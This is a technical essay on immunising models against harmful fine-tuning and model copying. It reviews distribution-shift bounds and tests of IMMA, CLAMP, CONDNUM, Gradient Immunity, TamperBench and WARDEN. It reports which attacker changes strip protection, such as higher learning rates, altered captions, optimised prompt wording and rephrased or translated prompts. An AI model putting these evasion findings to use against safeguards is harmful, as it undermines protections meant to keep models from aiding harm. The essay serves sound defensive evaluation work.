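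Imagine drawing a shadow dataset and an attacker's dataset side by side, with $n$ independent examples in each. It is possible to draw them so that the two examples in each pair are identical with probability $1-d$. All $n$ pairs are then identical with probability $(1-d)^n$, and identical datasets give identical attacks. So

$$\mathrm{TV}(S^n,R^n)\;\le\;1-(1-d)^n.$$

*On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) uses an equivalent rule that distances $a$ and $b$ combine to at most $a+b-ab$. With a distance of $d=0.01$ per example and $n=100$ examples, the combined distance is at most about 0.63. A defence that fails 5% of the time on shadow datasets could then fail up to 68% of the time on the attacker's. With 500 examples, the limit on the combined distance is above 0.99, and the guarantee is worthless because the bound on the failure rate exceeds 100%.

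These figures are what the bound permits, not predictions of how often the defence will fail. One reason is that the real distance between the datasets may be far below the limit. Kontorovich gives two cases with the same distance per example. For datasets of 100 examples, the first case could be a feature, such as a foreign language, that appears in 1% of the attacker's examples and never in the shadow data. The attacker's dataset contains at least one such example with probability 0.63, which is also the distance between the datasets. The second could be a feature that appears in 50.5% of the attacker's examples and 49.5% of the shadow examples. It is hard to tell from 100 examples which source they came from, so the distance is at most 0.1.

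Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that explains the difference. Each example has a score

$$u(x)=\frac{r(x)-s(x)}{r(x)+s(x)},$$

which is 1 or −1 if only one source could have produced the example and 0 if both are equally likely to. If $U_1,\dots,U_n$ are the scores of $n$ examples from an equal mixture of the sources, then, up to a constant factor,

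$$\mathrm{TV}(S^n,R^n)\approx\min\Big\{1,\;\mathbb{E}\sqrt{U_1^2+\dots+U_n^2}\Big\}.$$

One foreign-language example adds 1 to the sum under the root. When every example differs slightly, each adds only 0.0001, and the root is 0.1. A few unmistakable examples can therefore separate two datasets more than a slight difference in every example.

The other reason is that the attack may hardly depend on the difference. Total variation measures how well a test could tell the two kinds of dataset apart. At a distance of 0.63, the best possible test would identify the source about 82% of the time. An attacker's training run isn't designed to distinguish them, but the bound has to allow for the extreme case in which a single unfamiliar example turns a failed attack into a complete success. If replacing one of the 100 examples changes the attack success rate by at most one percentage point, the expected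 success rate also changes by at most one point, because only one example differs on average. A defender would need evidence for such a limit, though, and it would be hard to prove for a large neural network.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes a defence, BECON, that used BeaverTails as shadow data and was tested against an attacker whose harmful examples came from another collection, PureBad-100. The change of data seems to have mattered little. After fine-tuning on three ordinary tasks, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data, the defended Llama model had harmfulness scores of 2.5 to 3.0, compared with 11.3 to 15.8 for an undefended one. Two text collections with hardly any examples in common probably have a distance close to 1, so the bound would have been consistent with any result.

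The calculation can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the attacker draws examples independently. Suppose the shadow data come equally from five websites, while each attacker takes all their data from one of the five, chosen at random. A single example from an attacker then has the same distribution as a shadow example, so $d$ is 0, even though a whole dataset from one site is easy to distinguish from a mixture of all five.

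### Giving credit for similar examples

Total variation treats two examples as completely different even if they differ by one pixel. If an attacker brightens every photograph slightly, the total variation distance can be 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ accounts for how far apart examples are. It is the smallest average distance that the examples of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) uses it to bound a model's error on new data.

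This requires a Lipschitz condition, meaning that the failure score changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance between two inputs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_R[\phi]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_S[\phi]+K\,W_1(S,R).$$

We can prove the bound by pairing each shadow example with an attacker's example so that the average distance between paired examples is as small as possible. The scores in each pair differ by at most $K$ times the distance between the two examples, and averaging over the pairs gives the bound. *On the Generalization for Transfer Learning* (2022) uses this inequality to compare a model's loss on two sources.

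If brightening moves every photograph by 0.1 and $K$ is 0.5, the failure rate can rise from 5% to at most 10%. The bound also extends to datasets of $n$ examples without growing with $n$. If moving one example by one unit changes the attack success rate by at most $K/n$, the expected success rates under $S$ and $R$ differ by at most $K\,W_1(S,R)$.

The Lipschitz condition is the difficult part. A score that is 1 when a prompt gets through and 0 when it doesn't can jump between two nearly identical prompts. A defender could use a smoother score, such as the probability that the classifier gives the wrong answer, but $K$ might still be huge, as adversarial examples show. For text, the defender also has to choose how to measure the distance between two prompts.

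### The shift theorem for MISLEADER

Cheng and colleagues have a Wasserstein bound for their model-copying defence, MISLEADER, which uses altered training pictures as shadow queries. The bound concerns a copier who has no suitable pictures and trains a generator to make them. Let $P$ be the distribution of ordinary pictures and $P_g$ the distribution of the generator's pictures. If $f$ is the original model, $h$ is the copy and $\ell$ measures how much their answers differ, then

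$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(f,h)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(f,h)\big]\,\Big|\;\le\;2\rho K\,W_1(P,P_g).$$

Each model's output changes by at most $K$ per unit of change in the picture, and $\ell$ changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of change in either output. The factor of 2 appears because changing the picture changes both outputs.

The left side of the inequality is the copier's generalisation gap, which compares how closely the copy matches the original on ordinary pictures and on the generated pictures used to train it. The defender's altered pictures don't appear in the inequality, so the theorem can't show how much protection is lost when those pictures poorly imitate the copier's queries. That would require a bound on the difference between a copy trained on the altered pictures and one trained on the real queries.

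The theorem gives only an upper bound, so a larger distance allows a larger gap but doesn't guarantee one. It therefore doesn't establish Cheng and colleagues' claim that a larger distance makes copying harder. If a copy matches the original on every possible picture, the gap is zero however far apart the two distributions are. To guarantee protection, the defender would need a lower bound on the copy's error.

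### Three sources of error

A defence can do worse in use than in its developer's tests for three reasons. The developer may have too few shadow examples, so the measured failure rate is high or low by chance. The developer may have fitted the defence to those particular examples, through training or repeated tuning. Or the attacker's data may come from a different distribution than the shadow data.

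Suppose a developer trains a defence on 1,000 shadow examples. Attacks succeed 2% of the time on those examples, 6% on 400 fresh examples from the same source, and 30% on a real attacker's data. The rise from 2% to 6% comes mainly from the defence fitting its training examples. With only 400 fresh examples, the 6% has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points either way. The rise from 6% to 30% comes mainly from the attacker's data having a different distribution.

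With 100 times as many examples of both kinds from the same source, the margin would shrink to about 0.2 points. The effect of fitting would also shrink, to perhaps 0.4 points if it falls with the square root of the number of examples, as it does in many bounds. The difference of about 24 points would remain, because the extra examples contain no information about data the attacker has that the shadow source lacks.

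*Lecture 2*, a set of course slides by Tian (2024), gives a bound with the same structure. One term shrinks as the number of training examples grows, while the terms for total variation and for differences in the correct answers don't depend on that number. The bound in Cheng and colleagues' other theorem also shrinks with more data, but the theorem assumes that the copier's queries have the same distribution as the defender's pictures, so it covers only the errors that come from a finite sample.

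Even a careful imitation of a known dataset can differ greatly from the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures, taking pictures from the same sources and giving labellers the same instructions. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new ImageNet pictures and 3 to 15 points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 pictures.

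Small differences in how people selected pictures probably caused the drop in accuracy, since Recht and colleagues almost recovered the original ImageNet accuracy by keeping only the easiest of their candidate pictures. Chance can't explain the ImageNet results, because the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is only about one percentage point. Overfitting is also an unlikely explanation, even though researchers had tuned models on the old test sets for nearly ten years. It should have made improvements on the old pictures carry over less and less to the new ones, but each point of improvement on the old set came with 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set.

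The study tested ordinary classifiers. A defender has a harder job, because they have to imitate a data source they have never seen. Encouragingly, the classifiers ranked in almost the same order on the new pictures, so a test can rank models correctly even when it overstates how well they work. This might also hold for defences if the attacker's data differ from the shadow data by accident.

### Average and worst case

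If attackers chose their data without regard to the defence, the defence's average performance over plausible datasets would be a reasonable measure of its strength. Developers who weaken a model's safeguards by accident choose data in roughly this way.

An attacker who can examine the defence first will choose data that defeat it. Suppose there are ten collections of harmful examples. Against defence A, attacks succeed 5% of the time with nine of them and 90% of the time with the tenth. Against defence B, they succeed 20% of the time with every collection. The average success rate is lower against A, at 13.5% compared with 20%, but an attacker who tries all ten against A will find the tenth and succeed 90% of the time.

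The defender therefore has to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;F(\theta,Q),$$

where $F(\theta,Q)$ is the expected success of an attack with data from $Q$, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of distributions that the attacker might use. The minimum comes first because the defender has to commit to $\theta$ before the attacker chooses $Q$.

The bounds above can be far too pessimistic about a typical attacker but realistic about an informed one. An attacker whose prompts differ from the shadow data by accident is very unlikely to raise failure from 5% to the 25% that the bound permits. An attacker who can test prompts against the classifier will search for 200 replacements that get through, and may come close to 25%. Similarly, someone fine-tuning a model can look for the few unusual examples that have the greatest effect.

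An attacker can get past the defence without understanding it, by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. An attacker who has downloaded the model's weights can keep trying in private for as long as they have the computing power.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for worst-case testing of released models that covers the full range of changes someone could make to the weights, including fine-tuning, removing parts of the model and merging it with other models. But the worst case over every conceivable dataset and procedure is probably complete failure, so the defender still has to choose the set $\mathcal{U}$. It could contain every distribution within a certain distance of the shadow data, but then the defender needs a way to measure that distance.

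### Measuring the distance

Ben-David and colleagues note that it is impossible to estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Two samples of long prompts from the same source usually share no prompts, so comparing them directly would give a distance of 1, although the true distance is 0.

The Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate from examples when the data has many dimensions. A small colour picture from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) explains that the error in estimating a distribution from $n$ examples shrinks only as $n^{-1/k}$ in $k$ dimensions, and that no method does better in general. Halving the error therefore requires $2^k$ times as much data, or about 1,000 times as much in ten dimensions. Real photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways, but probably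 still in too many for an accurate estimate.

Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019) show in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* that estimating the distance between two data sources takes much less data in principle if the sources differ in only a few directions. They conjecture, however, that any method fast enough to use would still need far more data than that.

Ben-David and colleagues suggest measuring only the differences that a limited class of classifiers can detect. One trains a classifier from that class to tell the two sources apart, then tests it on equal numbers of examples from each. If its error rate is $e$, the estimated distance is $2(1-2e)$, which ranges from 0 for guessing to 2 for perfect separation. An error rate of 10% gives 1.6. Moderately sized samples are enough to estimate the distance if the classifiers are simple.

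All these methods need examples from both sources, and before release the defender has none from the attacker. A bound in *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017), which uses the measured distance between two samples and allows for chance, also needs inputs from the new data, though not the correct answers. About two thirds of the bounds reviewed in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) also contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that some bounds are not even well defined when one source contains inputs that never occur in the other. A defender can measure the distances between public collections, but this doesn't show how much the attacker's data differs from them.

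A correct measurement of distance could still mislead, because many differences between datasets have no effect on the attack. If one collection of harmful questions ends every question with two question marks and another uses one, a classifier can separate them perfectly, but a model will probably learn much the same from both. A difference that looks irrelevant can also matter a great deal. Changing only the harmless part of the attacker's data doubled the attack success rate against PATCHER, although comparing only the harmful examples would have given a distance of zero.

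It may be more useful to compare how datasets change the model. Kontorovich cites the data-processing inequality, which implies that putting two random datasets through the same training procedure can't increase the total variation distance between them. Training may reduce it considerably, because different examples can change the weights in similar ways. A defender could fine-tune copies of its model on several collections and compare how far and in which directions the weights move. PATCHER uses its shadow data only to calculate this displacement, so two collections that gave the same displacement in every round would produce the same defence, however different their texts.

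## Tests in which the attacker's data differ from the defender's

A developer can't measure how far its shadow data are from an unknown attacker's data, but it can test a finished defence with data from a source it didn't use in training. Li and colleagues at Virginia Tech published a systematic test of this kind in November 2026. They tested four immunisation methods, changing one part of the attack at a time: the harmful data, the fine-tuning method or the starting weights.

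### The four methods

IMMA and MIMA protect image generators. Zheng and Yeh (2023) found in *IMMA* that a little fine-tuning brings back an artist's style or a kind of object that developers have erased from a model. IMMA therefore simulates this fine-tuning and changes the model's weights to raise the attacker's loss. The simulated attacker takes only one step per round, but continues from where it stopped in the previous round. When Zheng and Yeh restarted it every round, a test attacker could relearn the concept.

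IMMA's objective has no term for the protected task. It limits the damage only by leaving most of the model unchanged and altering the layers that connect the text to the picture. In tests with ten kinds of object, an image classifier recognised the erased object in 45.5% of pictures after fine-tuning without IMMA and in 2.2% with it. But recognition of the other nine objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3%, which Zheng and Yeh acknowledge as a limitation.

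MIMA, from *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (2024), protects several concepts at once. In each round, the defender fine-tunes the model on each concept separately and merges the results into one model. The defender then adjusts the original weights to make the merged model worse at all the concepts.

*Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues, 2026) presents the third method, CLAMP, which is meant to make each step of harmful fine-tuning smaller than the one before. If the first step has length $s$ and every later step is at most a fraction $q$ of the previous one, the attacker can move the model no further than $s/(1-q)$, however long the training lasts. With $q=0.9$, that limit is ten times the first step. Chris Thomas co-authored both this paper and the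 Virginia Tech study.

CONDNUM, from *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, slows the attacker down by raising the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio between the loss's sharpest and gentlest curvature. The attacker must take steps small enough for the sharpest direction, so progress is slow in the gentlest one. Each step of plain gradient descent removes about $1/\kappa$ of the remaining error in that direction. Removing 90% of the error takes 22 steps if $\kappa$ is 10 and about 2,300 if it is 1,000. BECON, the later defence in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, also raises the condition number and adds plateaus where the harmful loss hardly changes.

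### How the study measures protection

Li and colleagues tested IMMA and MIMA on the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, CONDNUM on a small image classifier, and CLAMP on both and on three small language models. The main tests on the image generator used the styles of Van Gogh, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng, Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan. The tests on the classifiers used harmless tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones. These tasks were recognising dishes, flowers and, in two separate datasets, car models.

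The study reports protection as a similarity gap ratio (SGR), which Zheng and Yeh introduced:

$$\mathrm{SGR} = 100 \times \frac{U_{\text{ordinary}} - U_{\text{immunised}}}{U_{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

$U$ measures how well the attacker does after fine-tuning either the ordinary model or the immunised one. An SGR of 0 means no protection, and a negative value means the immunised model learned the harmful task better than the ordinary one. On flowers, for example, the attacker's average accuracy was 75.2% with the ordinary classifier and 71.2% with CONDNUM's, an SGR of about 5.

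For the image generator, $U$ is the similarity between the attacker's pictures and a set of reference pictures. Li and colleagues calculate the SGR with three measures of similarity and average the results. For IMMA and Van Gogh, the three values were 4, 28 and 21. Even unrelated pictures are somewhat similar, so the SGR can't get close to 100, and a value of 20 doesn't mean that the attacker still gets four fifths of the style. The numbers are more useful for comparing attackers.

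### Pictures from another source

In the standard test, the defender's and the attacker's pictures both come from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Li and colleagues replaced the attacker's 20 pictures with 20 from SDXL, a newer generator, and kept the same caption. The table gives the SGR for each source.

| Artist | IMMA, same source | IMMA, new source | CLAMP, same source | CLAMP, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
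| Van Gogh | 17.6 | 15.5 | 18.4 | 12.8 |
| Tyler Edlin | 18.6 | 17.1 | 40.1 | 32.4 |
| Kilian Eng | 21.8 | 10.3 | 21.5 | 11.3 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 18.4 | 11.4 | 30.5 | 20.0 |
| Kelly McKernan | 23.6 | 12.2 | 37.2 | 29.9 |
| Average | 20.0 | 13.3 | 29.5 | 21.3 |

Protection fell in all ten cases, but on average IMMA retained about two thirds of it and CLAMP nearly three quarters. IMMA's small drops for Van Gogh and Edlin are within the variation between runs.

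This change of data is fairly mild, because both sets are machine-made imitations from the same caption. Photographs of real paintings would probably differ more. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the reference pictures still came from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Training on SDXL's pictures may have made the ordinary model's output less similar to them too, which would lower the SGR without helping the attacker. Li and colleagues rule this out for several other changes by reporting the underlying similarities, but they report only the SGR for this one.

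They also tested CONDNUM with a defender that knew the names of the harmful classes but had no photographs of them. The defender generated its shadow data with FLUX.2, another image generator, while the attacker trained on real photographs.

| Task | SGR, real shadow data | SGR, synthetic shadow data | Final accuracy, ordinary model | Final accuracy, synthetic shadow data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (Stanford) | 21.0 | 6.7 | 33.0% | 33.0% |
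| Cars (VMMRdb) | 35.6 | 6.5 | 14.7% | 15.3% |
| Flowers | 5.6 | −5.0 | 78.1% | 79.9% |

With synthetic shadow data, immunisation slowed the attacker slightly on the two car tasks, but by the end of training the attacker did at least as well on all three tasks as it did with the ordinary model. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of image generators, because only the defender's data changed between the two versions of the test.

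However, the defender with real shadow data had the same photographs that the attacker used. The comparison therefore combines the effect of having different pictures with the effect of having artificial ones. Immunising a third model on other real photographs would separate the two effects and better represent a defender that collects its own data.

### Other changes to the attacker

The next table gives the average SGR over the five artists for each type of change.

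| Change to the attacker | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Random noise added to the pictures | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| New source of pictures | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Pictures altered using the immunised model's gradients | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| Different captions | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| New source, altered pictures and different captions together | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Rescaled starting weights | 8.1 | 9.6 |
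| Higher learning rate | 3.5 | 9.2 |

Changing the captions but not the pictures removed more than half of IMMA's protection. Li and colleagues found that immunisation had made the model's text layers 58 to 111 times more sensitive to the protected artist's name, but only 11 to 15 times more sensitive to other artists' names. The defender wanted to block the artist's style, but much of the protection depended on the artist's name appearing in the text. Shadow data for an image generator therefore need varied text as well as varied pictures.

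MIMA's average SGR across four groups of artists was 20.8 in the standard test, 8.2 with different captions and −5.3 with a higher learning rate.

On the classifiers, random noise made little difference to CONDNUM, but pictures altered using the model's gradients lowered its SGR from 21.0 to −2.3 on the Stanford cars and from 5.6 to −1.4 on flowers. A different optimiser lowered it from 35.6 to 10.1 on the other car dataset, which is unsurprising because the theory behind CONDNUM describes an attacker that uses the same step size in every direction.

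After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the three language models protected with CLAMP gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of test requests. When the attacker optimised the wording of its training requests against the protected model, the rate rose to between 60% and 82%. But the optimised wording also made the attack much stronger against unprotected models. Judging from the reported figures, one of the three models gave harmful answers only about 6% of the time after ordinary harmful fine-tuning even without CLAMP, so CLAMP had little to prevent. With the optimised wording, that model's rate was 57.8% without CLAMP and 59.8% with it.

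Li and colleagues attribute their results to overfitting, meaning that immunisation works only against attackers like the simulated one. Their follow-up test casts doubt on this explanation for the learning rate. They immunised the models again, giving the simulated attacker the same raised learning rate as the real one. IMMA's average SGR was 6.0, compared with 6.8 when the learning rates differed, and CLAMP's was 14.7, compared with 20.6. If the mismatch had caused the loss of protection, matching the rates should have restored it. A higher learning rate probably just makes the attack too strong for these methods.

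A similar test for captions is less informative. Immunising with five captions instead of one left IMMA's SGR almost unchanged, at 8.8, against an attacker who used different captions. But all five contained the artist's name and the attacker's captions didn't, so the extra captions didn't cover this difference.

### Evidence that protection can carry over

Earlier papers are more encouraging. Zheng and Yeh immunised a model against DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the generator's weights, and attacked it with Textual Inversion, which only learns a new word to describe the pictures. They then swapped the two. The protection seemed to work in both directions, but they show only sample pictures and report no measurements.

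IMMA was also tested on photographs of real objects. The attacker's new word differed from the one in the simulation, because a defender couldn't know which word an attacker would use. By one of the similarity measures, the average SGR was 36.6 against Textual Inversion and 12.0 against DreamBooth. The SGR against DreamBooth was negative for two of the ten objects, a chair and a lighthouse. Thirty people compared sample pictures made with and without IMMA, and all of them found the pictures made without it closer to the real objects.

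Sarker and colleagues report that CLAMP withstands long fine-tuning of classifiers, image generators and language models. This matters because an attacker who holds the weights can keep training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that researchers usually test defences against a fixed amount of training, and they argue that defences erode when the attacker continues beyond it.

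In some cases in the Virginia Tech study, much of the protection survived. CLAMP's SGR for Kelly McKernan's style fell from 37.2 in the standard test to 31.9 after all three changes to the data. CONDNUM's SGR on the VMMRdb cars fell from 35.6 to 26.6 when the attacker altered its pictures using the model's gradients. But it is hard to tell in advance where protection will last. Tyler Edlin's style had slightly more protection than McKernan's in the standard test, with an SGR of 40.1, but this fell to 17.9 after the three changes.

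### A threshold set on known harmful samples

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, published in August, rely on known harmful samples even more directly. They add a fixed component after a language model's last layer. Write $h$ for the model's internal activations at that point and $W$ for a fixed matrix. The component calculates

$$r(h) = \frac{\lVert hW\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

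The defender builds $W$ from directions that its harmful samples hardly use, so $r(h)$ is close to zero for those samples. During fine-tuning, the component blocks the gradient of any sample whose ratio is at or below a threshold $\tau$, so the earlier layers learn nothing from it. Huang and colleagues set $\tau$ to the highest ratio among the defender's harmful samples. If that is 0.0036, the component blocks the gradient of a new harmful sample with a ratio of 0.003, but not of one with a ratio of 0.005.

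The method assumes that the attacker can't remove or bypass the component. This is a strong assumption when the attacker has the weights, and the paper offers only a preliminary way to make removal harder.

In the main tests, fine-tuning on harmful samples didn't raise the attack success rate. With Llama and samples from JailbreakBench, the rate stayed at 1%, compared with 74% for an unprotected model. But the attacker trained only layers before the component and used only samples covered by the threshold. The component blocked every gradient, so the weights weren't updated. The tests confirm that the component works as designed, but they don't measure transfer.

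A threshold that blocks every known harmful sample can also block harmless ones. With samples from BeaverTails, the threshold blocked 21% of harmless samples for one model and 31% for the other. More shadow data can make this worse. In a test that required the component to block 95% of the harmful samples used to build it, all harmless samples passed when it was built with about 200 harmful samples, but only a little over 60% passed when it was built with 500.

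Huang and colleagues also continued training at three learning rates on data unlike the samples they had used to set the threshold. At the lowest rate, the component still blocked all the harmful reference samples and let 78% of the harmless ones through. At the middle rate, it still blocked all the harmful samples but let only 59% of the harmless ones through. At the highest rate, it blocked none of the harmful samples, because training had changed the activations that the ratio depends on.

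The paper's main text calls some of the new training data harmful, but its appendix calls the same data harmless. If the appendix is right, an honest user could disable the protection by accident. The test also measured only which samples the component blocked, so it is unclear how harmful the model would have become.

### Comparing defences under the same rules

Every defence described so far was tested with its own attacks, scores and settings, which makes the results hard to compare. *TamperBench*, released in February 2026, provides a common test procedure for language models. It runs nine attacks, including fine-tuning on harmful data, on harmless data and on data in other languages. For each combination of model and attack, it tries 40 settings and keeps the one that makes the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro by more than 10%.

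Harmfulness is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model answers harmful requests. Without the limit on lost usefulness, one search reduced Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models in the main comparison, including five with published defences, scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. The benchmark's developers also applied seven defences themselves to three models with about eight billion parameters. On two of these models, Booster and three other defences stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's average score. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The version of TAR published by its own developers did better by 0.12 in the worst case, but its exam score was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

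The results were better against an attack deliberately weakened by using few training steps and few harmful examples. Undefended versions of Qwen3-8B and a Llama model both scored 0.56 for harmfulness after it. Once the developers had tuned Booster against this attack, Qwen3-8B scored only 0.07, but the Llama model still scored 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of the defences they tuned. Booster's apparent effectiveness therefore depended heavily on which attack a developer chose to report.

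A defence called CRL gave some protection against accidental damage. It lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made almost no difference against malicious attacks.

*TamperBench* is better at showing whether a defence fails than why it fails. Its attacks differ in their data, methods and settings, and the search picks whichever combination works best, so a successful attack doesn't show which of the defender's guesses was wrong. The seven defences also mostly used the settings from their original papers, which may not suit the newer models. The experiments cover only defences meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests, not ones that remove dangerous knowledge.

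### Designing a test

A developer can combine the controlled changes in the Virginia Tech study with the search in TamperBench. The test needs an undefended control model, which should have had the same safety training or erasure as the defended model and differ only in lacking the immunisation. The developer should run every attack on both models. Without the control, a low success rate could mean that the attack was weak, as it seems to have been for one of CLAMP's language models.

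The attacker's data should include fresh examples from the defender's own source and complete datasets from several other sources, none of which the developer used for training or tuning. For each source, the developer should search over the attacker's settings, including the length of training, separately for the defended and undefended models, because the best settings for one may be poor for the other. The developer should choose the settings using one set of test questions and report results on another. In tests of model copying, the search should also include methods that select which outputs the student learns from.

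Suppose a developer trains a defence on source A and gets these attack success rates.

| Attacker's data | Undefended | Defended | Share of successes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples from A | 60% | 15% | 75% |
| Source B | 60% | 36% | 40% |
| Source C | 75% | 66% | 12% |
| Source D | 40% | 30% | 25% |

The developer should report the first row separately from the others. The average success rate against the defended model is 37%, but it depends on how many unfamiliar sources the developer happened to include. It would be 26% with only A and B.

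In the control, source B is exactly as strong as A against the undefended model, so the defence's weaker performance against B probably comes from the difference in data. Source D is weaker than A, yet the defence prevents a much smaller share of D's successes. The result for source C is harder to interpret because C is a stronger attack even against the undefended model, which was also a problem with PATCHER's results on Toxic-DPO.

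The developer should test each change on its own and then test the changes together. In the Virginia Tech study, combining all three changes to the data gave the lowest SGR in seven of ten cases and tied for the lowest in another. In the remaining two, a single change lowered the SGR further, so Li and colleagues warn against assuming that the effects add up.

Testing a defence with attack data from a handful of sources gives only a rough idea of what other attackers could do. If the defence holds for five sources chosen at random, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such sources for which it would fail is $1-0.05^{1/5}$, or about 45%. With 20 sources, the limit is still 14%. These limits assume that sources are chosen at random, which is not how informed attackers choose their data.

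## Ways to depend less on one guess about the attacker

When testing shows that a defence fails on unfamiliar data, the simplest remedy is to simulate several attackers with different data or models during training. This assumes that a real attacker will resemble at least one of them, and each added attacker requires more computation. The simulated attackers also need to differ from each other. MISLEADER used three defenders with different architectures. DOGe added a second proxy student from the same model family as the first, which made little difference.

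### Generating more shadow data

A developer that has used up the available collections can generate new examples. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a language model trained to refuse elaborate attack prompts may still answer a harmful request if someone translates it or puts it in the past tense. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), adds new phrasings to the training data.

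DAT writes the prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. The developer gives it a harmful answer, and it fills in prompts that might have led to that answer. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful replies from the model they were protecting. They trained that model to refuse these prompts, even after small changes to the numbers that represent each word. They report that it resisted a range of attacks considerably better than models trained on fixed datasets.

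They also prove a bound on how much the expected loss can differ between the generated prompts and the prompts people would naturally write for the same answer. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most $\varepsilon$ on average, and the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, the difference is at most $2M\varepsilon$. This is the prompt classifier bound from the section on distance, rescaled for a loss with a wider range, and it has the same weakness, since nobody knows $\varepsilon$. It also describes natural phrasing, which an attacker need not use, and it covers all the generated prompts rather than the 16 most harmful. The harmful answers still come from one existing collection, so DAT adds phrasings but no new subjects.

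### Training against the worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust optimisation prepares a model for every data distribution in a chosen set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to a 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. If the set contains every distribution within a certain distance of the shadow distribution $S$, the worst-case problem from the section on distance becomes

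$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,S)\le r} F(\theta,Q),$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance, $r$ is the radius of the set and $F$ is again the attack's expected success. With a radius of zero, this is ordinary training on the shadow data.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) applies this to harmful prompts in a method called WARDEN. The method measures distance by KL divergence, which gives the inner problem a simple solution. Each training example gets a weight proportional to $e^{L_i/t}$, where $L_i$ is the model's loss on the example after a simulated attack and $t$ shrinks as the radius grows. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 1 and a tenth has a loss of 3. Ordinary training gives the tenth 10% of the weight. WARDEN gives it 12% if $t$ is 10 and 45% if $t$ is 1.

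A distribution at a finite KL divergence from the training examples can contain only those examples, though in different proportions. WARDEN therefore prepares a model for attackers who favour the hardest known prompts, but its set contains no new prompts, however large the radius. A set based on the Wasserstein distance could include new examples close to the old ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN with 40 harmful requests and four types of attack. When they added it to one existing training method for the language model Mistral-7B, the average attack success rate fell from 44.1% to 20.6%. When they added it to a stronger method, the rate fell from 10.0% to 5.6%, a difference of only about seven attacks out of 160.

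### MeCo

In *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training* (2023), Wang, Shen and colleagues proposed MeCo, which uses distributionally robust training to defend image classifiers against copying. They assume that the copier has no suitable pictures and trains a generator to make queries. They also assume that the defender can't tell which queries come from a copier and doesn't know the copier's strategy or architecture.

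The service adds noise to every query before classifying it. A small network $h_\omega$ calculates the noise from the picture $x$ and a random input $\epsilon$, so the same picture gets different noise each time. Noise would normally make the service worse for customers too, so the defender trains this network together with the classifier $T_\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta,\omega}\;\max_{\mu:\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\Vert\mu_0)\le\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[L\big(T_\theta(x+h_\omega(x,\epsilon)),\,y\big)\big]$$

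while keeping the average change in the returned probabilities below a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big\lVert T_\theta(x+h_\omega(x,\epsilon))-T_\theta(x)\big\rVert_1\le\tau.$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the distribution of the defender's training pictures, $y$ is the correct label, and $\mu$ ranges over distributions of pictures that customers might send.

The worst case in this objective is therefore the most difficult group of customers. The objective has no term for the copier, and the defender simulates no attack. Training teaches the noise network to leave the answers to familiar pictures almost unchanged, but does not limit how much it changes the answers to unfamiliar pictures, which usually include a copier's generated queries.

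In each round, the defender alters a batch of training pictures in two steps that raise the classifier's loss, while pushing the pictures apart so they stay varied. These altered pictures stand in for difficult pictures from customers. The defender then adds the noise and updates both networks to give correct labels and stable probabilities.

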